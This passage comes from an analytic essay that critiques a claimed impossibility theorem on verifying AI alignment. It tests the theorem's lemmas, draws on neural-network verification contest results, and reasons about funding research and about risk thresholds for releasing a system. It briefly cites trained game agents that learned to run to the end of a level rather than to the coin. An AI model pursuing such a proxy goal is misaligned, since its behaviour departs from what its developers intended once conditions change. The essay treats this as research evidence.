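- tractability: its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the system's size.

A verifier that rejects everything has all three properties if their definitions are read literally. But in the proofs, generality also includes completeness, which means certifying every aligned system. Gumbau Mezquita, who derives a similar three-way conflict, names completeness explicitly. So the theorem rules out a fast verifier that never makes a mistake, but not a fast one that rejects every misaligned system along with some aligned ones.

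Agarwal also claims that a verifier can have any two of the properties. For finite networks this is trivially true. A verifier that rejects everything is sound and fast, one that certifies everything is complete and fast, and one that searches exhaustively is sound and complete. But Agarwal also includes AI models that can run any program, and for those Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that is both sound and complete, however slow. To get a sound and fast verifier, Agarwal proposes restricting the inputs to a bounded range. That isn't enough, because the hardness result Agarwal relies on already holds for bounded ranges.

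### Is the proof correct?

According to the first of the paper's two main theorems, two networks can give the same output on every possible input although only one is aligned. Agarwal starts from the fact that swapping two neurons, along with their connections, changes a network's internals but none of its outputs, and then argues that internals determine how a system behaves when conditions change. One piece of evidence comes from agents trained on a game in which the coin always lay at the end of the level. They learned to run to the end instead of to the coin.

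But an agent that seeks the coin and one that seeks the end of the level act the same only on the training levels. They act differently when the coin is somewhere else. Two networks that match on every input would also match in new conditions, because new conditions only supply new inputs. The same objection applies to Agarwal's other evidence.

The second theorem is the trilemma itself, which Agarwal builds from three lemmas:

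1. A sound and complete verifier can't be fast, because exact verification is NP-complete for ordinary feedforward networks and undecidable for systems that can run any program.
2. A sound and fast verifier can't be complete, because it must give the same verdict on two networks with identical outputs, and only one of them may be aligned.
3. A complete and fast verifier can't be sound, because it sees finitely many outputs, and some other system matches those and misbehaves elsewhere.

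The second lemma depends on the first theorem and fails with it. Its proof also never uses the verifier's speed. If the proof were valid, no sound verifier could be complete, however long it ran, which contradicts the claim that any two properties are compatible.

The third lemma holds for a tester who sees only outputs, but a verifier can also read the weights. If a network's last step always multiplies a nonnegative number by −2, the verifier can tell from that weight that the output is never positive, even with infinitely many possible inputs.

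That leaves the first lemma, which is enough on its own because "sound and complete, therefore not fast" means the same as "no verifier has all three properties". For feedforward networks, the lemma depends on the assumption that P ≠ NP. It also relies on a 2017 proof by Guy Katz and colleagues. Sälzer and Lange (2022) found flaws in that proof in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. One step involved guessing an input without showing that it could be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange repaired the proof and showed that the problem stays hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

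### Which premise could go, and at what cost?

Completeness is the obvious candidate. A simple sound checker computes lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value, one layer at a time. Suppose the input *x* lies between 0 and 1, two neurons both copy it, and the output is the first minus the second. The output is always 0, but the checker doesn't track the fact that the two neurons are equal, so it concludes only that the output lies between −1 and 1. It therefore can't certify that the output never exceeds 0.5, even though the network is safe.

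Splitting the range lets the checker certify the network, because its upper limit is then 0.5 for *x* between 0 and 0.5 and also for the other half. But a network with many inputs may need an enormous number of splits, which brings back the exponential time. The designer can choose when to stop splitting and reject whatever remains uncertified.

A checker that has to learn how to judge reasoning may make many more mistakes if it must be sound, meaning that it never accepts bad reasoning. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) compares ways of learning to judge step-by-step reasoning from feedback. With 1,024 candidate rules, a learner that may err in both directions can keep its mistakes to about ten, while a sound learner may make 1,023 in the worst case, all of them rejections of good reasoning.

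A developer could instead keep the checker exact but stop requiring it to handle every network. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) considers brute-force methods that take roughly *n*^((*ℓ*−1)*d*) steps for a network with *d* inputs and *ℓ* layers, including the output layer, of up to *n* neurons each. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, that is about 100 million steps with two inputs and about 10^40 with ten.

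Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, tested mathematically whether the hard cases depend on having exactly the right weights, by encoding hard logical formulas as networks and adding random noise to every weight. The margin between "safe" and "unsafe" grows in proportion to the length of the formula, and so does the total effect of the noise. Sufficiently weak noise therefore almost never changes the answer, and the hard cases stay hard unless fast randomised methods can solve every problem in NP. Soltanalian does not claim that trained networks are typically hard to verify.

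### How large is the loss on systems people would build?

The best evidence comes from an annual contest for verification programs, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. For one set of problems, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers to be certifiable. The tool that later won the contest tried to prove, for 10,000 images per network, that no small change to the pixels could make the network's answer wrong. It hit the 1,000-second time limit on 2,994 of the 60,000 checks, about 5%. The table covers the four networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs.

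| Network | Largest change per pixel value (scale 0–255) | Images classified correctly | Proved correct despite changes | Checks unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wide | 2 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Wide | 8 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

In the second row, the share of images the network classifies correctly is 25 percentage points higher than the share with a proof. Unfinished checks explain at most 14 of these points. For the other 11 or so, the tool found an altered image that the network misclassifies, so even a better checker could not have certified those cases. In the third row, real failures account for at least 20 of the 22 points. Training for certifiability also lowers accuracy, since ordinary networks classify well over 90% of these photographs correctly.

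So hardness causes only a modest loss on these systems. We don't know how far that result extends to large language models. The contest's VGG-16 image classifier has 138 million parameters, but its vision transformers have only two or three layers, and most of the image problems concern tiny changes to one picture. Nobody has stated alignment as a condition on outputs that such a tool could check.

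### What would show that the model does not fit?

The theorem is about all networks, so certifying even a thousand of them wouldn't refute it. But an experiment can test the bridging assumption that the networks people build resemble the hard cases. If they do, unfinished checks should become much more common as networks grow. The contest results are mixed. Widening the network more than doubled the unfinished checks when the permitted changes were small, but made no difference when the changes were larger.

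If a sound checker certified nearly all the systems developers wanted to use, and its running time grew slowly with system size, that would show that the worst-case model is a poor guide. The model would fit well if the share of unfinished checks rose towards 100%, even for networks trained to be certifiable. Anyone who uses the theorem to argue for abandoning verification should state, before the experiment, which result would change their mind.

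### Turning the answers into a degree of belief

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg point out in *Probing the Improbable* (2008) that an argument that something is completely impossible shows this only if the argument is sound. They estimate the chance that it is sound by multiplying the chances that the theory is adequate, that the model is adequate given the theory, and that the calculation is correct. Multiplying similar chances works for an impossibility theorem. The values here are only illustrative.

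| Question | Chance of "yes", given "yes" to those above | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Is the proof correct? | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Does its model apply to the systems in question? | 0.7 | 0.69 |
| Is the forced failure large enough to matter? | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| Is there no weaker goal that would serve? | 0.5 | 0.10 |

These numbers give about a 10% chance that the theorem rules out what the researchers actually wanted. The 0.98 applies to the trilemma's main conclusion, and the value for Agarwal's second lemma would be close to zero.

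A computer-checked proof would raise the first value to nearly 1, but the product would rise only from 0.103 to 0.105. Doubling the third value would double the product. Once a careful reading has found no errors in the proof, someone with a month to assess a new theorem should therefore usually spend most of it examining the size of the effect.

The method is easy to abuse because adding more questions, each with a chance below 1, can make any argument look weak. The condition in the middle column guards against this. If a "yes" to the earlier questions makes a later "yes" nearly certain, that later value should be close to 1.

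A low product also doesn't show that the goal is achievable. Suppose that, if the theorem doesn't block it, the project still has a 60% chance of failing for other reasons, such as nobody being able to define harm. The total chance of failure is then

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.64.

The theorem has raised it from 60% to 64%.

### What to do in the meantime

A research project with a 36% chance of success is worth funding if success would be worth more than about 2.8 times the project's cost. Without the theorem, the threshold would have been 2.5 times. The theorem changes the decision only for projects whose value falls between those thresholds, and funders can rarely estimate the value of success that precisely.

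A funder can also recover more easily from pursuing something unattainable than from giving up too early. The pursuit loses money each year, but the funder can stop. A funder who gives up too early may never find out, because nobody is working on the problem any more. This difference favours continuing at a modest scale and paying first for whatever would change the product most. In the example, a study showing that the forced failure is large would raise the product to about 0.34, and one showing that it is trivial would reduce it to zero. The difference also favours putting more people on sound, incomplete checkers, which the trilemma leaves open, than on exact ones.

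Whether to release a system is a separate decision. A 10% chance that a guarantee is unattainable is a reason to keep looking for it rather than release the system without it. If a disaster would do 100,000 times as much harm as the release would do good, the release is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster, over the whole time the system is in use, is below one in 100,000. If tests and monitoring can bring the developer's estimate down only to one in 1,000, the developer should not proceed. For a tool whose mistakes are minor and reversible, the same evidence may be enough to justify release.

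Such estimates are rough, and people will dispute them. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares them with the judgement of the engineers who warned about the space shuttle *Challenger*, also without large statistical trials to draw on. It argues that rough estimates are all anyone has when a choice is unavoidable and doing nothing is one of the options.

A certificate wouldn't remove all doubt either, since the checker may have bugs. In the 2026 contest, the winning tool solved more than 3,000 problems, and the organisers marked one of its answers as wrong or lacking a required counterexample. A developer who needs a risk below one in 100,000 can't rely on one such program alone and would want a second, independent check.

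If nobody can give the guarantee for a certain kind of system, the developer's risk threshold stays the same. The developer can build a different kind that a sound checker will accept, or limit what the system can do. If neither brings the risk below the threshold, the developer should not release the system.
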